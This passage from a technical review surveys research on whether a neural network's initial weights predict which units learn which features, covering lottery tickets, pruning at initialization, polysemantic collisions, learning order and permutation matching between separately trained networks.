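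A lucky neuron needs far fewer examples because it has to pick out the relevant switches from s candidates instead of n. It needs on the order of s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1), which in the example is about 1,300 instead of 125,000, ignoring constant factors. Fewer connections make lucky neurons rarer but faster to learn, and a wider network is more likely to contain one. For even k, Edelman and colleagues proved that a network with width proportional to (n/s)^k learns the task with 99% probability from a number of examples proportional to (s/k)^(k−1) n² log n. They also proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If width, data and training time are all too small, then for some choice of the k switches the weights will very probably develop as they would have without any information about the bulb.

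About 200,000 training runs followed, using 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. Starting each neuron with two connections worked best. Networks with ordinary random weights, in which every neuron starts connected to every switch, behaved broadly similarly, although the theorems do not cover them. The runs mainly measured whether whole networks succeeded, so they support the idea that width provides more chances but do not test whether anyone could have predicted which neurons would succeed.

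### Data with several sufficient cues

A network may also be able to recognize a class from any one of several features. For example, a photograph of a car usually shows both wheels and headlights, and either is enough to recognize the car. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses this situation, starting with a thought experiment that has two classes and two features for each. Both features of the class are present in 80% of the examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%.

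The network quickly learns one cue for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the second cue, so it memorizes them using incidental noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. Since the two cues are equally useful and equally common, the random starting weights determine which one the network learns, and each is equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a large number of classes.

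If a network fails to learn the second cue because the error signal runs out, restoring the signal should let it learn that cue. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different seeds gives an ensemble that responds to both cues. Its output is more confident for a car that shows both cues than for a car that shows one, so a new network trained to copy that output has to learn both. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Single ResNet-34 image classifiers averaged 71.7% accuracy, and an ensemble of ten reached 76.9%. A single network trained to imitate the ensemble reached 73.7%, which fits the explanation, although other benefits of imitation could also have contributed.

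Heat maps of ten ResNet-34s marked the areas of a picture that most affected each network's answer. They showed that networks with different seeds recognized the same cars by different parts, which confirms that the seed affects which cue a network uses. Allen-Zhu and Li did not try to predict the preferred cue from a ResNet's initial weights. That would be much harder than in the thought experiment, where the cues are fixed directions in the data.

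### The order in which dormant neurons activate

Networks that start with very small weights often learn in steps. The loss stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly when the network acquires a feature, and then flattens again. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned this pattern into a procedure for predicting the drops. At any moment they divide the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. A dormant neuron has a utility, defined as

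U = average over inputs of (the neuron's output × the network's remaining error),

with the neuron's weights scaled to length one. The utility is high if the neuron already points towards something that the network still gets wrong.

While they are dormant, neurons do not affect the error and so do not affect each other. Each turns in the direction that increases its utility and slowly grows. Let κ be the number of factors in the neuron's product, two for a ReLU neuron and three for one that squares its input. The length of the neuron's weights, ‖θ‖, then grows at a rate proportional to κU‖θ‖^(κ−1). Adding up κU over time gives the accumulated utility, and the neuron activates when this reaches a threshold that depends only on its starting length:

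- −log ‖θ(0)‖ for κ = 2
- (‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − 1) / (κ − 2) for κ > 2.

The two formulas imply that the same initial lead matters more with three factors than with two. If two neurons have equal utilities and starting lengths of 0.011 and 0.010, their thresholds with two factors are 4.51 and 4.61, so the larger neuron activates 2% sooner. With three factors the thresholds are 89.9 and 99, and it activates 9% sooner. After the first neuron activates, the procedure lets the active neurons reduce the error as far as they can, recalculates the utilities of the dormant neurons from the remaining error, and determines which of them activates next.

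Kunin and colleagues tried this on modular addition with 18 squaring neurons. They represented each number by a shifted copy of one pattern, built from three waves with magnitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order. The estimated wait for each wave is proportional to one over the cube of its magnitude, so halving the magnitude makes the wait about eight times as long, other things being equal. When they ran the procedure numerically from the network's starting weights, its predictions closely matched the real training run. They also applied it to a simplified transformer, in which attention heads compete to learn the directions along which the data vary most, starting with the direction of greatest variation.

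In these examples, the data determine the order in which the network learns the features, and the starting weights determine which unit learns each one. The order is easier to predict because it doesn't depend on the weights. Predicting which unit will learn a feature requires tracking all the dormant units as they compete, which is a simplified form of training.

Kunin and colleagues' proof that their procedure matches gradient descent as the starting weights approach zero covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron receives a single input that no other neuron receives. The neurons are therefore not interchangeable, and knowing which input the network will learn next is enough to identify the neuron that will learn it. For networks with interchangeable neurons, the evidence comes from simulations.

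### When two features favour the same neuron

In the cases so far, each neuron has ended up with one feature. But interpretability researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They usually explain these by saying that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons.

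The model is a small network trained to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. The input has n features, of which only one is present at a time, and the hidden layer has m neurons, with m at least as large as n. A penalty on activity pushes the network to represent each feature with as few neurons as possible. For each feature, connections stronger than a certain threshold grow and weaker ones shrink. The threshold rises during training until only one neuron is left, usually the one that had the strongest connection to the feature at the start.

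Nothing prevents two features from having the same favourite. For any given pair the chance is 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m.

With 256 features and 256 neurons, this gives about 128 collisions. With 4,096 neurons, 16 for every feature, it still gives 8, and reducing the expected number to one would take more than 32,000 neurons. Only about half of the collisions last, because two features can share a neuron indefinitely only if they push it in opposite directions. If they push it in the same direction, they interfere and the stronger one drives the other out. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons was close to the predicted n²/4m.

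A forecaster could compute these collisions from the initial weights, which show each feature's strongest connection. The rule is only a tendency, however, because a feature displaced from its most strongly connected neuron has to settle in another. The count also depends on the features never appearing together. If two features that shared a neuron sometimes occurred in the same input, the network would make errors on those inputs, and training would probably separate some of the pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, describes the mechanism as established in simplified settings and observed in trained models. It adds that a neuron's mixed responses do not reveal whether they came from a chance collision or from a shortage of neurons, so someone who saw only the finished network could easily confuse the two causes.

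### The features have to be known in advance

To apply any of these rules, a forecaster needs to know the features before training. In modular addition, mathematics supplies them: the frequencies follow from the structure of the task. Allen-Zhu and Li's cues and Lecomte and colleagues' features are part of the definition of the data. With sparse parities the requirement defeats the purpose. A list of the relevant switches would let someone find the lucky neurons at a glance, but whoever has that list has already solved the task. (Wang's rule about conserved imbalance did not need the feature's direction, but only because there was a single feature to learn and all the neurons started at the same angle to it.)

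Theories of other networks have the same requirement. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate a language model's internal activity into features. It proves that in a wide enough autoencoder, each feature very probably has its own neuron that starts out strongly aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the others. This early focus allows the neuron to match the feature almost perfectly later. The proof compares the starting weights with the true features, but in practice people train sparse autoencoders because they don't know the true features.

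Even measuring specialization after training can depend on this knowledge. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 4,096 neurons on artificial data in 25 clusters, each with its own direction that mattered for the answer. About 16% of the active neurons in ReLU networks, and 78% in networks with GELU, a smoother activation function, specialized in a single cluster. They established this by comparing the trained weights with the directions they had built into the data.

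For natural data, one could try taking the features of a trained network and looking for early traces of them in a new one. This is most promising for features of the raw input, which exist before training starts. Later layers of a deep network respond to features that earlier layers have to construct first. An induction head, for example, relies on a previous-token head, and no head does that job reliably at the start of training. The future induction head then has little to be aligned with, so the comparison that works for a frequency or a light switch has no obvious counterpart.

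## What lottery tickets reveal about the initial weights

Researchers use pruning, the removal of weights from a network, to look for the initial weights that the network needs to learn its task. They can do this without first listing the features it uses.

Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy. But when they gave the small network new random weights and trained it from the start, it usually ended up less accurate than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that such networks could train well if each surviving weight went back to its own initial value. Their procedure is called iterative magnitude pruning:

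1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Reset the other remaining weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

Step 3 produces a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. If the small network matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps, the mask and the initial values together form a winning ticket.

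Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a network of 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. The ticket left after seven rounds had 21% of the weights and reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets stayed as accurate as the full network until about 3% of the weights remained. With the same masks but new random values, accuracy began to fall when 21% of the weights remained, and training took 2.5 times as long as with the original values. In three larger image networks, the best tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks.

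Frankle and Carbin compare initialization to a lottery. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that a few are likely to start with weights that suit training. They also conjectured, without testing it, that ordinary training finds and trains one of these subnetworks. If so, the initial weights already indicate which parts of the network will learn the task.

The lottery ticket procedure cannot show that a winning ticket can be predicted from the initial weights, because the mask that defines the ticket comes from the trained network. To find the ticket with 21% of the weights, Frankle and Carbin had to train the network to the end seven times. The ticket's weights also move further during training than the other weights do, so they do not start close to their final values.

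The method also found no winning tickets in two deeper networks at the usual learning rate. In one of them, VGG-19, the original initial values worked no better at that rate than new random ones. For larger networks, researchers therefore usually rewind the weights to an early training step, when training is less sensitive to noise, instead of to their initial values.

### Pruning before training

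A forecaster would need to find the mask without training the network first. Several methods attempt this by giving each initial weight w a score:

- Magnitude pruning uses |w| and removes the lowest scores.
- SNIP uses |w × g|, where g is the gradient of the loss for that weight on a small sample of data, and removes the lowest scores.
- GraSP uses −w × h, where h is the weight's entry in the product of the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives. It removes the highest scores, which is supposed to keep the gradient strong.
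- SynFlow makes all weights positive, sets every input to one, and adds up the outputs to get R. It removes the weights with the lowest |w × ∂R/∂w| and needs no data.

Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so if its gradient is g, the loss changes by about −w × g. SNIP's score is the size of that change. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.10, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.6 scores 0.06, so SNIP would remove the second weight first.

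*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared the four methods on four image classifiers. The methods generally did better than random pruning but worse than magnitude pruning after training. In VGG-16, for example, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without loss of accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93% for pruning after training.

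They then shuffled each mask within its layers, keeping the number of weights in each layer the same. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. It also stayed the same when they gave the surviving weights new random values. With GraSP, accuracy held even when they kept the weights it rated worst and removed the ones it rated best. The methods were useful for setting how many weights to keep in each layer, but their choice of individual weights was no better than chance. By contrast, shuffling a mask or redrawing the weights reduces accuracy when the mask comes from magnitude pruning after training.

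The useful information in magnitude pruning came from differences in weight size between layers. Standard initialization gives smaller weights to layers whose neurons have more connections, so removing the network's smallest weights prunes those layers more heavily. When Frankle and colleagues started all layers with weights of the same typical size, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) found that shuffling or redrawing the surviving weights hardly changed their distribution.

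Winning tickets can fail the same tests. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets reset to their initial weights all did as well as with masks chosen using the real images, so the pruning methods had used hardly any information about the task. The researchers then drew masks at random, using a simple formula to set the share of weights kept in each layer. In a ResNet, the share in layer l of L is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), so later layers keep less. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The full network reached 94.6%.

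| Mask and starting weights | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, initial weights | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| SNIP, initial weights | 92.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| GraSP, initial weights | 92.8% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Random mask with the formula, initial weights | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Mask from the trained network, trained weights | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |

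Only the last row, where the weights keep their trained values, stands out. When Su and colleagues shuffled those values within each layer, accuracy with 90% of the weights removed fell from 94.1% to 92.4%, about the level of an ordinary lottery ticket. So in a network of moderate size, there may be nothing special about the individual initial weights that a mask keeps, even when the mask is chosen after full training. This doesn't contradict the handwritten-digit results, which came from a much smaller network.

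### Do individual initial weights matter at all?

The shuffling tests show that these scores fail to pick out important weights, but such weights might still exist. One weakness of the scores is that they measure each weight separately. If two weights have the same effect, removing either one barely changes the network's performance, so both may get low scores, even though removing both would make performance much worse.

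In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) held a network's weights fixed, gave each one a probability of being kept, and adjusted all the probabilities together by gradient descent on the training data. In one version, they applied this method directly to the random initial weights to produce masks, which specify the weights to keep. Shuffling these masks or redrawing the weights reduced accuracy, especially when few weights remained. Some combinations of initial weights are therefore better than others, and they can be found without training the weights.

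However, the standard search made 160 passes through the data, as many as ordinary training. A quicker version needed 20 passes but started from a network that had already trained for 7.5 passes. With 1.44% of a ResNet-20's weights left, it reached 79.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7% for SNIP and 80.9% for a lottery ticket rewound to the same early step. The search finds a subnetwork that can learn the task, but ordinary training of the full network may rely on different weights, so the search may not predict which weights the full network will use.

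A mask also selects individual weights rather than whole neurons. Frankle and colleagues found that magnitude pruning before training left nearly every neuron with some of its connections. SNIP disconnected 5 to 32% of neurons entirely, depending on the network, and SynFlow disconnected 29 to 69%. If most neurons survive, the mask gives little information about which of them will matter.

Early-bird tickets come closer to identifying individual units. *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets* (You et al., 2020) removed whole channels, which are units of an image network that each detect one pattern anywhere in the picture. According to Frankle and colleagues, it did this after about 20 passes through the data, whereas lottery-ticket researchers rewind to the first or second pass. For comparison, Frankle and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks trained for 160 passes. The method shows early in training which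 channels the network can do without, but not what the remaining channels will respond to.

For individual weights, the useful information may take much longer to become visible. Frankle and colleagues took a mask from a finished ResNet-20 and applied it to the same network's weights at step 1,000 of about 62,000. Masks based on the sizes of the weights during training did not give equally good results until step 25,000. By step 1,000 the network already contained a subnetwork that would train well, but the sizes of the network's weights did not yet show where it was.

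### Signs and sizes

The sign of an initial weight may matter more than its size. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) kept the masks of winning tickets in small networks and changed the initial values in three ways. They drew new random values, shuffled the old ones within each layer, or set all weights in a layer to the same size. After any of these changes, the tickets still trained well if every weight kept its original sign, but did worse if the signs changed too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training can easily adjust a weight's size but can't easily move it through zero to the other sign.

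The masks again came from trained networks, so this result doesn't show that the initial signs alone identify the useful weights. Iterative magnitude pruning keeps the weights that are large after training, and many of these will have started with the sign they needed. Someone who sees only the initial weights doesn't know which signs are right.

Later work suggests that the useful signs come from training. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) applied the mask and signs of a trained sparse network to a new random network, which kept only the sizes of its own weights. After training, the new network was nearly as accurate as a full network. Frankle and others had earlier transferred signs without sizes and got worse results. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and depend more on size than on sign. They trained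 the first network to tolerate having these layers reset.

Every network on the straight line between the two networks' final weights had low error. This suggests, though only indirectly, that neurons in the same positions learned to do similar jobs. If so, the borrowed signs and mask had more influence on what each neuron learned than the second network's own initial weights did.

*Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) adds that methods that start with a full network and prune it during training learn the right weight signs early. A sparse network that starts with random signs does worse, and closing this gap is still an open problem. Signs may therefore help with detection early in training, but nobody has shown how to identify the right signs from the initial weights.

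### Subnetworks that work without training

Applying a mask to an untrained network can make it perform far better than chance. Zhou and colleagues took masks from trained networks, applied them to the initial weights, and tested the results on handwritten digits. Their best simple masks kept the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, and reached 80% accuracy. Giving all the kept weights in a layer the same magnitude raised accuracy to 86%. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, this method reached 41%.

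"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" argues that "masking is training". Pruning sets to zero the weights that ended training near zero. Many of these had been moving towards zero, so the mask finishes a change that training began. In a test of this explanation, freezing the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero usually made the tickets worse. Setting to zero only the pruned weights that had moved towards it, and freezing the rest at their initial values, produced tickets that did as well as the originals or better.

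A strong lottery ticket is an untrained subnetwork that already performs well. Mathematicians have proved that large enough random networks contain them. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports a theorem by Burkholz that any network of a given depth and width can be obtained by pruning a random network with one extra layer and a width larger by a logarithmic factor. A modest increase in width is enough because the number of subsets of weights grows so fast. Ten random weights have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have over a million. Each subset has its own sum, so one of the sums is likely to be close to any moderate value that a target network needs.

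These theorems weaken the case for prediction. If a random network contains a subnetwork for almost any function of a certain size, then the existence of one for a particular task doesn't distinguish that task from others or identify the units that will perform it.

Finding a strong ticket also takes work. A method called edge-popup gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. The user has to choose in advance what share of each layer to keep. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) point out that even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations of these shares.

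Their solution is to add an equal number of dummy scores that belong to no weight. In each layer, the top half of the combined list wins. The more dummy scores win, the fewer real weights remain, so the competition determines what share of its weights each layer keeps. They tested this on small pictures of clothing in ten classes, using networks with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The untrained subnetwork reached 82.7% accuracy with 81% of the weights removed, and 78.0% with 90% removed. Edge-popup, which keeps the same fixed share of weights in every layer, reached 77.7% with 90% removed, so at that size their method's advantage is almost entirely convenience. Masks from SNIP and GraSP gave about 10% when the weights stayed untrained, which is no better than guessing.

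Christopherson and colleagues say their search takes about as much computation as standard training. It uses the same data and the same kind of gradient descent, but changes scores instead of weights. The search is in effect another way to train the network, so using it to forecast what the network will learn does not avoid training.

### Finding the precursors of a neuron's function

None of these experiments checked what individual neurons do. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, did so in a network small enough to make this possible. Its task is to evaluate a logical formula such as

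(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H) or …

Each group of four variables is a clause, and the formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true.

The inputs first pass through a layer that mixes them, so the weights of a hidden neuron are hard to interpret directly. Multiplying the neuron's weights by those of the mixing layer gives its effective weight for each variable. For every clause, a neuron then has four effective weights, and their signs show whether it helps to detect that clause. Bebchuk and Shavit call a useful pattern of signs a code. There are two main kinds:

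- A neuron that raises the output needs four positive signs. With effective weights of 1 and a threshold of 3, it activates only if all four variables are true.
- A neuron that lowers the output needs one positive and three negative signs. With weights of 1, −1, −1 and −1, it activates if only the first variable is true, which is evidence that the clause is false. It stays silent if all four are true.

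The distance from a neuron's effective weights u to a code is the number of signs that are wrong:

d(u) = min over suitable codes t of the number of positions r where tᵣuᵣ < τ,

where each tᵣ is +1 or −1 and τ is a threshold that very weak weights fail to reach. If a neuron that raises the output has effective weights of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, its distance is 1. Each combination of a neuron and a clause is a site where a code could form.

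Bebchuk and Shavit trained full networks with 32 hidden neurons and then examined their initial weights. Of the sites that ended up with a code, 59.4% had started within one sign error of it. Of all sites, 38.9% had started within one error of at least one suitable code. This second requirement is looser for the neurons that lower the output, because they have four suitable codes per clause. A site that started within one error of a suitable code was therefore at least twice as likely to end up with a code as a site that started further away.

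This is a real signal in the initial weights, and anyone who knows the clauses can calculate it before training, but it is far from decisive. About 40% of the final codes formed at sites that started with two or more errors, and many promising sites did not form a final code.

### Half the codes return to the same neurons

Bebchuk and Shavit next made tickets from the trained networks. They estimated how much damage removing each weight feeding the 32 hidden neurons would do, and kept the half with the highest estimates rather than the largest weights. They then reset these weights to their initial values and trained again.

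| Network | Accuracy | Codes recovered on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 77.1% | – |
| Ticket, reset to initial weights | 76.7% | 53% |
| Random mask with as many weights | 73.6% | 20% |

The ticket performed almost as well as the full network, even though nearly half of the full network's codes did not reappear on the same neurons. In this experiment, the subnetwork's neurons therefore took on partly different roles than they had in the full network.

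The mask itself helped bring back the codes that returned. Because of the mixing layer, removing one weight changes a neuron's effective weights for many variables at once. Both kinds of mask left about 37% of all sites within one error of a code, but at the sites where the full network had ended up with codes, the figure was 67% for the tickets and 46% for the random masks. Since the ticket's mask came from the trained network, applying it moved the starting point towards the trained solution. The 53% therefore depends partly on information from training, unlike the distances measured in the full untrained network.

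Competition explains some of the failures. Promising sites were more likely to lose their code if the same neuron had many other promising sites. In one network, a neuron had the code for a certain clause after the masking, but by the end of training that code was on another neuron, and the first neuron had three other codes. This resembles the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues studied, where a feature that loses its most likely neuron ends up on another. A forecaster therefore can't judge each site separately, because the outcome at one site depends on what else its neuron might learn.

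Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a set of functions rather than their exact places, because tickets recovered more codes when a code counted in any neuron, not only its original one. But this looser count can't be lower than the same-neuron count, and each clause has only one code with four positive signs. Almost any network that solved the task in this way would therefore pass the looser test. This makes the evidence that the ticket determines which codes appear weaker than the evidence that codes move between neurons, which is strong.

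### An early test against other methods

If distance to a code is useful information, it should help to choose a good mask early in training. Bebchuk and Shavit ranked sites by their distance, by how far they had moved towards a code since the start, or by both. They kept the weights that best supported the top sites, reset the network and trained it. They compared the results with SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow, magnitude pruning and a rule modelled on early-bird tickets. They took the masks from networks trained for 0 to 20 passes through the data.

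The rules based on codes did better in most of these comparisons. Their networks were only slightly more accurate than those from magnitude pruning, but contained substantially more exact codes. Magnitude pruning caught up in accuracy when it used later passes, presumably because training had by then made the useful weights larger. In networks with 128 or 256 hidden neurons, all the methods that Bebchuk and Shavit tried came close to the highest possible accuracy.

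The comparison gave the new rules a large advantage because only they used the list of clauses, which is the solution to the task. The researchers counted the codes that the pruned network ended up with. A test of prediction would require using the initial weights to list neurons, then checking that list against the codes the full network later formed, but they did not do this. They limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

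### Being able to learn and having a role

The many lottery ticket experiments on image classifiers measured only accuracy, so they are evidence about which subnetworks can learn, not about which units will take which roles. A ticket that matches the full network's accuracy might use the same neurons for the same functions, or it might arrange them quite differently. Even for accuracy, the initial values of individual weights made a clear difference mainly in small networks or at extreme levels of pruning.

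The evidence on roles is much thinner and comes from one artificial task. In that task, the initial weights made some neurons more likely than others to take on a particular function. But even applying a mask from the trained network to the same initial weights recovered only about half of the codes on their original neurons. Someone forecasting from the initial weights alone would not have that mask, and outside such artificial tasks they would not have the list of clauses either.

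## Matching units across separately trained networks

In the experiments on logical formulas, researchers needed the list of clauses to find promising neurons. They could get similar knowledge from a trained network. Suppose they know what each unit in network A does and are about to train network B, which has the same design and training data but a different random seed. If they could match each unit in A to its counterpart in B, they could predict that the counterpart will take the same role. This would work only if the pairs can be recognized early in B's training and both units in a pair end up doing the same job.

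### Pairing units as an assignment problem

One way to pair the units in a layer is activation matching. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record how strongly each unit responds. They then calculate how similar each unit in A is to each unit in B, for example by correlating their responses, and look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Take a layer of three neurons with these similarities:

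| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

There are six possible pairings. With the partners of A1, A2 and A3 in that order, they are:

- B1, B2, B3: 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7
- B1, B3, B2: 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5
- B2, B1, B3: 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1
- B2, B3, B1: 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2
- B3, B1, B2: 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.3
- B3, B2, B1: 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6

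The best pairing matches A1 with B2, although A1 is more similar to B1, because B1 is the only good match for A2. It also matches A3 with B3, although their similarity is only 0.5. Every unit gets a match, whether or not the other network contains a unit with the same function.

Three layers of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways, which is too many to list. But pairing the neurons in one layer is a standard problem called linear assignment, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing quickly.

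Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, also matched units by their weights, without running any data through the networks. The similarity of two neurons is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The matching for one layer depends on the matchings for its neighbours, because a neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the neurons in the layer before. They proved that with two or more hidden layers, finding the best reordering of the whole network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their approximate method matches one layer at a time, solving an ordinary assignment problem while the other layers stay fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

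Comparing two neurons' weights can miss a similarity that comparing their activations would show. If two inputs always have the same value, a neuron that reads only the first and a neuron that reads only the second respond identically, but the dot product of their incoming weights is zero. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect. It matters because the inputs to a layer often vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs.

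Attention heads have a similar problem because the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. Two heads can attend identically on every text and still have completely different query and key weights. Bürgin and colleagues cite several methods from 2024 and 2025 that extend matching to transformers and to transformations other than reordering. With eight heads in a layer, the search would be trivial. But the experiments below all used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about heads in language models.

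### Testing a pairing by averaging

The usual test of a pairing is to average the two networks' weights. The two-neuron network in the first section shows why the order of the neurons matters. It outputs 9 for the inputs 2 and 1, and so does a copy with its neurons swapped. Averaging the two networks gives both neurons incoming weights of 0.75 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2.5, so the output becomes 10. For the inputs 1 and 3, the averaged network outputs 11.25 instead of 13. Swapping the copy's neurons back before averaging removes the error.

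Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss on the straight line between two networks:

barrier = max over λ of [L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − λL(θ₁) − (1 − λ)L(θ₂)],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the networks' weights and λ runs from 0 to 1. The error barrier is the same quantity with the share of wrong answers in place of the loss.

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their units. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture as a claim that nearly all solutions gradient descent finds for a sufficiently wide network have no barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered. If that is right, and if a low barrier means that paired units do the same job, a new network would contain counterparts of the units in one that researchers have already studied.

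Ainsworth and colleagues provided some of the best early evidence. After matching, they found no barrier between two very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Narrower networks still had barriers, and *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports that a different matching method left substantial barriers between VGG networks. These failures do not refute the conjecture, because the algorithms may have missed a better reordering. But Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed an artificial pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can only hold for the solutions that training tends to find.

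They also matched small fully connected networks at different points in training. Early on, they could not find a reordering that gave a low barrier, and low barriers appeared only gradually, which is discouraging for forecasters.

### Averaging untrained networks

In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of fully connected networks for five passes through Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They matched the units in each pair by their activations on 10,000 images, which eliminated the barrier in wide networks. They then applied the reordering found for the trained networks to the same networks' initial weights and averaged those weights.

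Each untrained network was no better than guessing, but the average of two was significantly better, and averaging more improved the result further. This is probably because neurons with similar functions after training had started with slightly similar weights, so averaging preserved what the weights had in common and cancelled some of the randomness.

This suggests that the initial weights had some connection to the units' later roles. However, the reordering came from trained networks, as did the masks that made untrained networks perform above chance, so it identifies those roles only in hindsight.

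Benzing and colleagues also computed reorderings earlier in training, after 0, 50 and 100 weight updates, and applied each one at different times. With batches of 100 images, 100 updates is about 3% of the five passes. They concluded that comparatively little training is needed to find a reordering that works for the initial weights. They measured the performance of the averaged network, so the test does not show how many neurons already had their final partners.

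They then found a reordering without any training. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two sets of initial weights, π a reordering, and g the gradient of the loss at θ₂. Moving from θ₂ towards π(θ₁) should lower the loss if the step points against the gradient, so they looked for the π that minimizes

(π(θ₁) − θ₂) · g.

This is another assignment problem. The basic version did not give good reorderings, but it worked after the gradient was replaced with the update direction of a more powerful optimizer and a second term was added to treat the two networks alike. With the resulting reordering, the averaged initial weights performed about as well as with the reordering found after training.

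This method uses only the initial weights and the data, so it can make a forecast before training. It is less clear what the method predicts. It chooses the reordering that should make the average perform well, so good performance shows that such a reordering exists but does not show that the paired neurons will take the same role. Benzing and colleagues did not check the pairs against the trained networks.

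Neither approach worked for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are closer to the image models people use in practice. Their averaged initial weights did not perform notably above chance. Even after training, a barrier usually remained, and higher learning rates made it larger. Benzing and colleagues take this as a sign that such networks reach solutions that differ by more than the order of their units.

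### When the reordering can be found

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, followed pairs of convolutional networks through training. Their main experiments used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They reordered the units of one finished network to match the other's, then applied the same reordering to the weights saved at every earlier stage. The error barrier between finished networks was about 70% without the reordering. With it, the barrier was 3 to 8% at every stage, including the start.

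The low barriers near the start of training are weak evidence for the pairing. An untrained network that guesses among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time. The average of two such networks also guesses, so its error is also about 90%, and the barrier is close to zero whatever order their units are in. The drop from 70% applies only to finished networks. A low barrier earlier in training supports the pairing only once the networks have learned enough for a wrong order to raise the averaged network's error.

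A forecaster needs the opposite test, which computes the reordering from early weights and applies it to the finished networks. Sharma and colleagues found that reorderings computed at initialization did not reduce the barrier between finished networks. This is unsurprising for matching by similarity, because the two networks' initial weights are independent random numbers. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the most similar of 512 candidates in the other network typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction.

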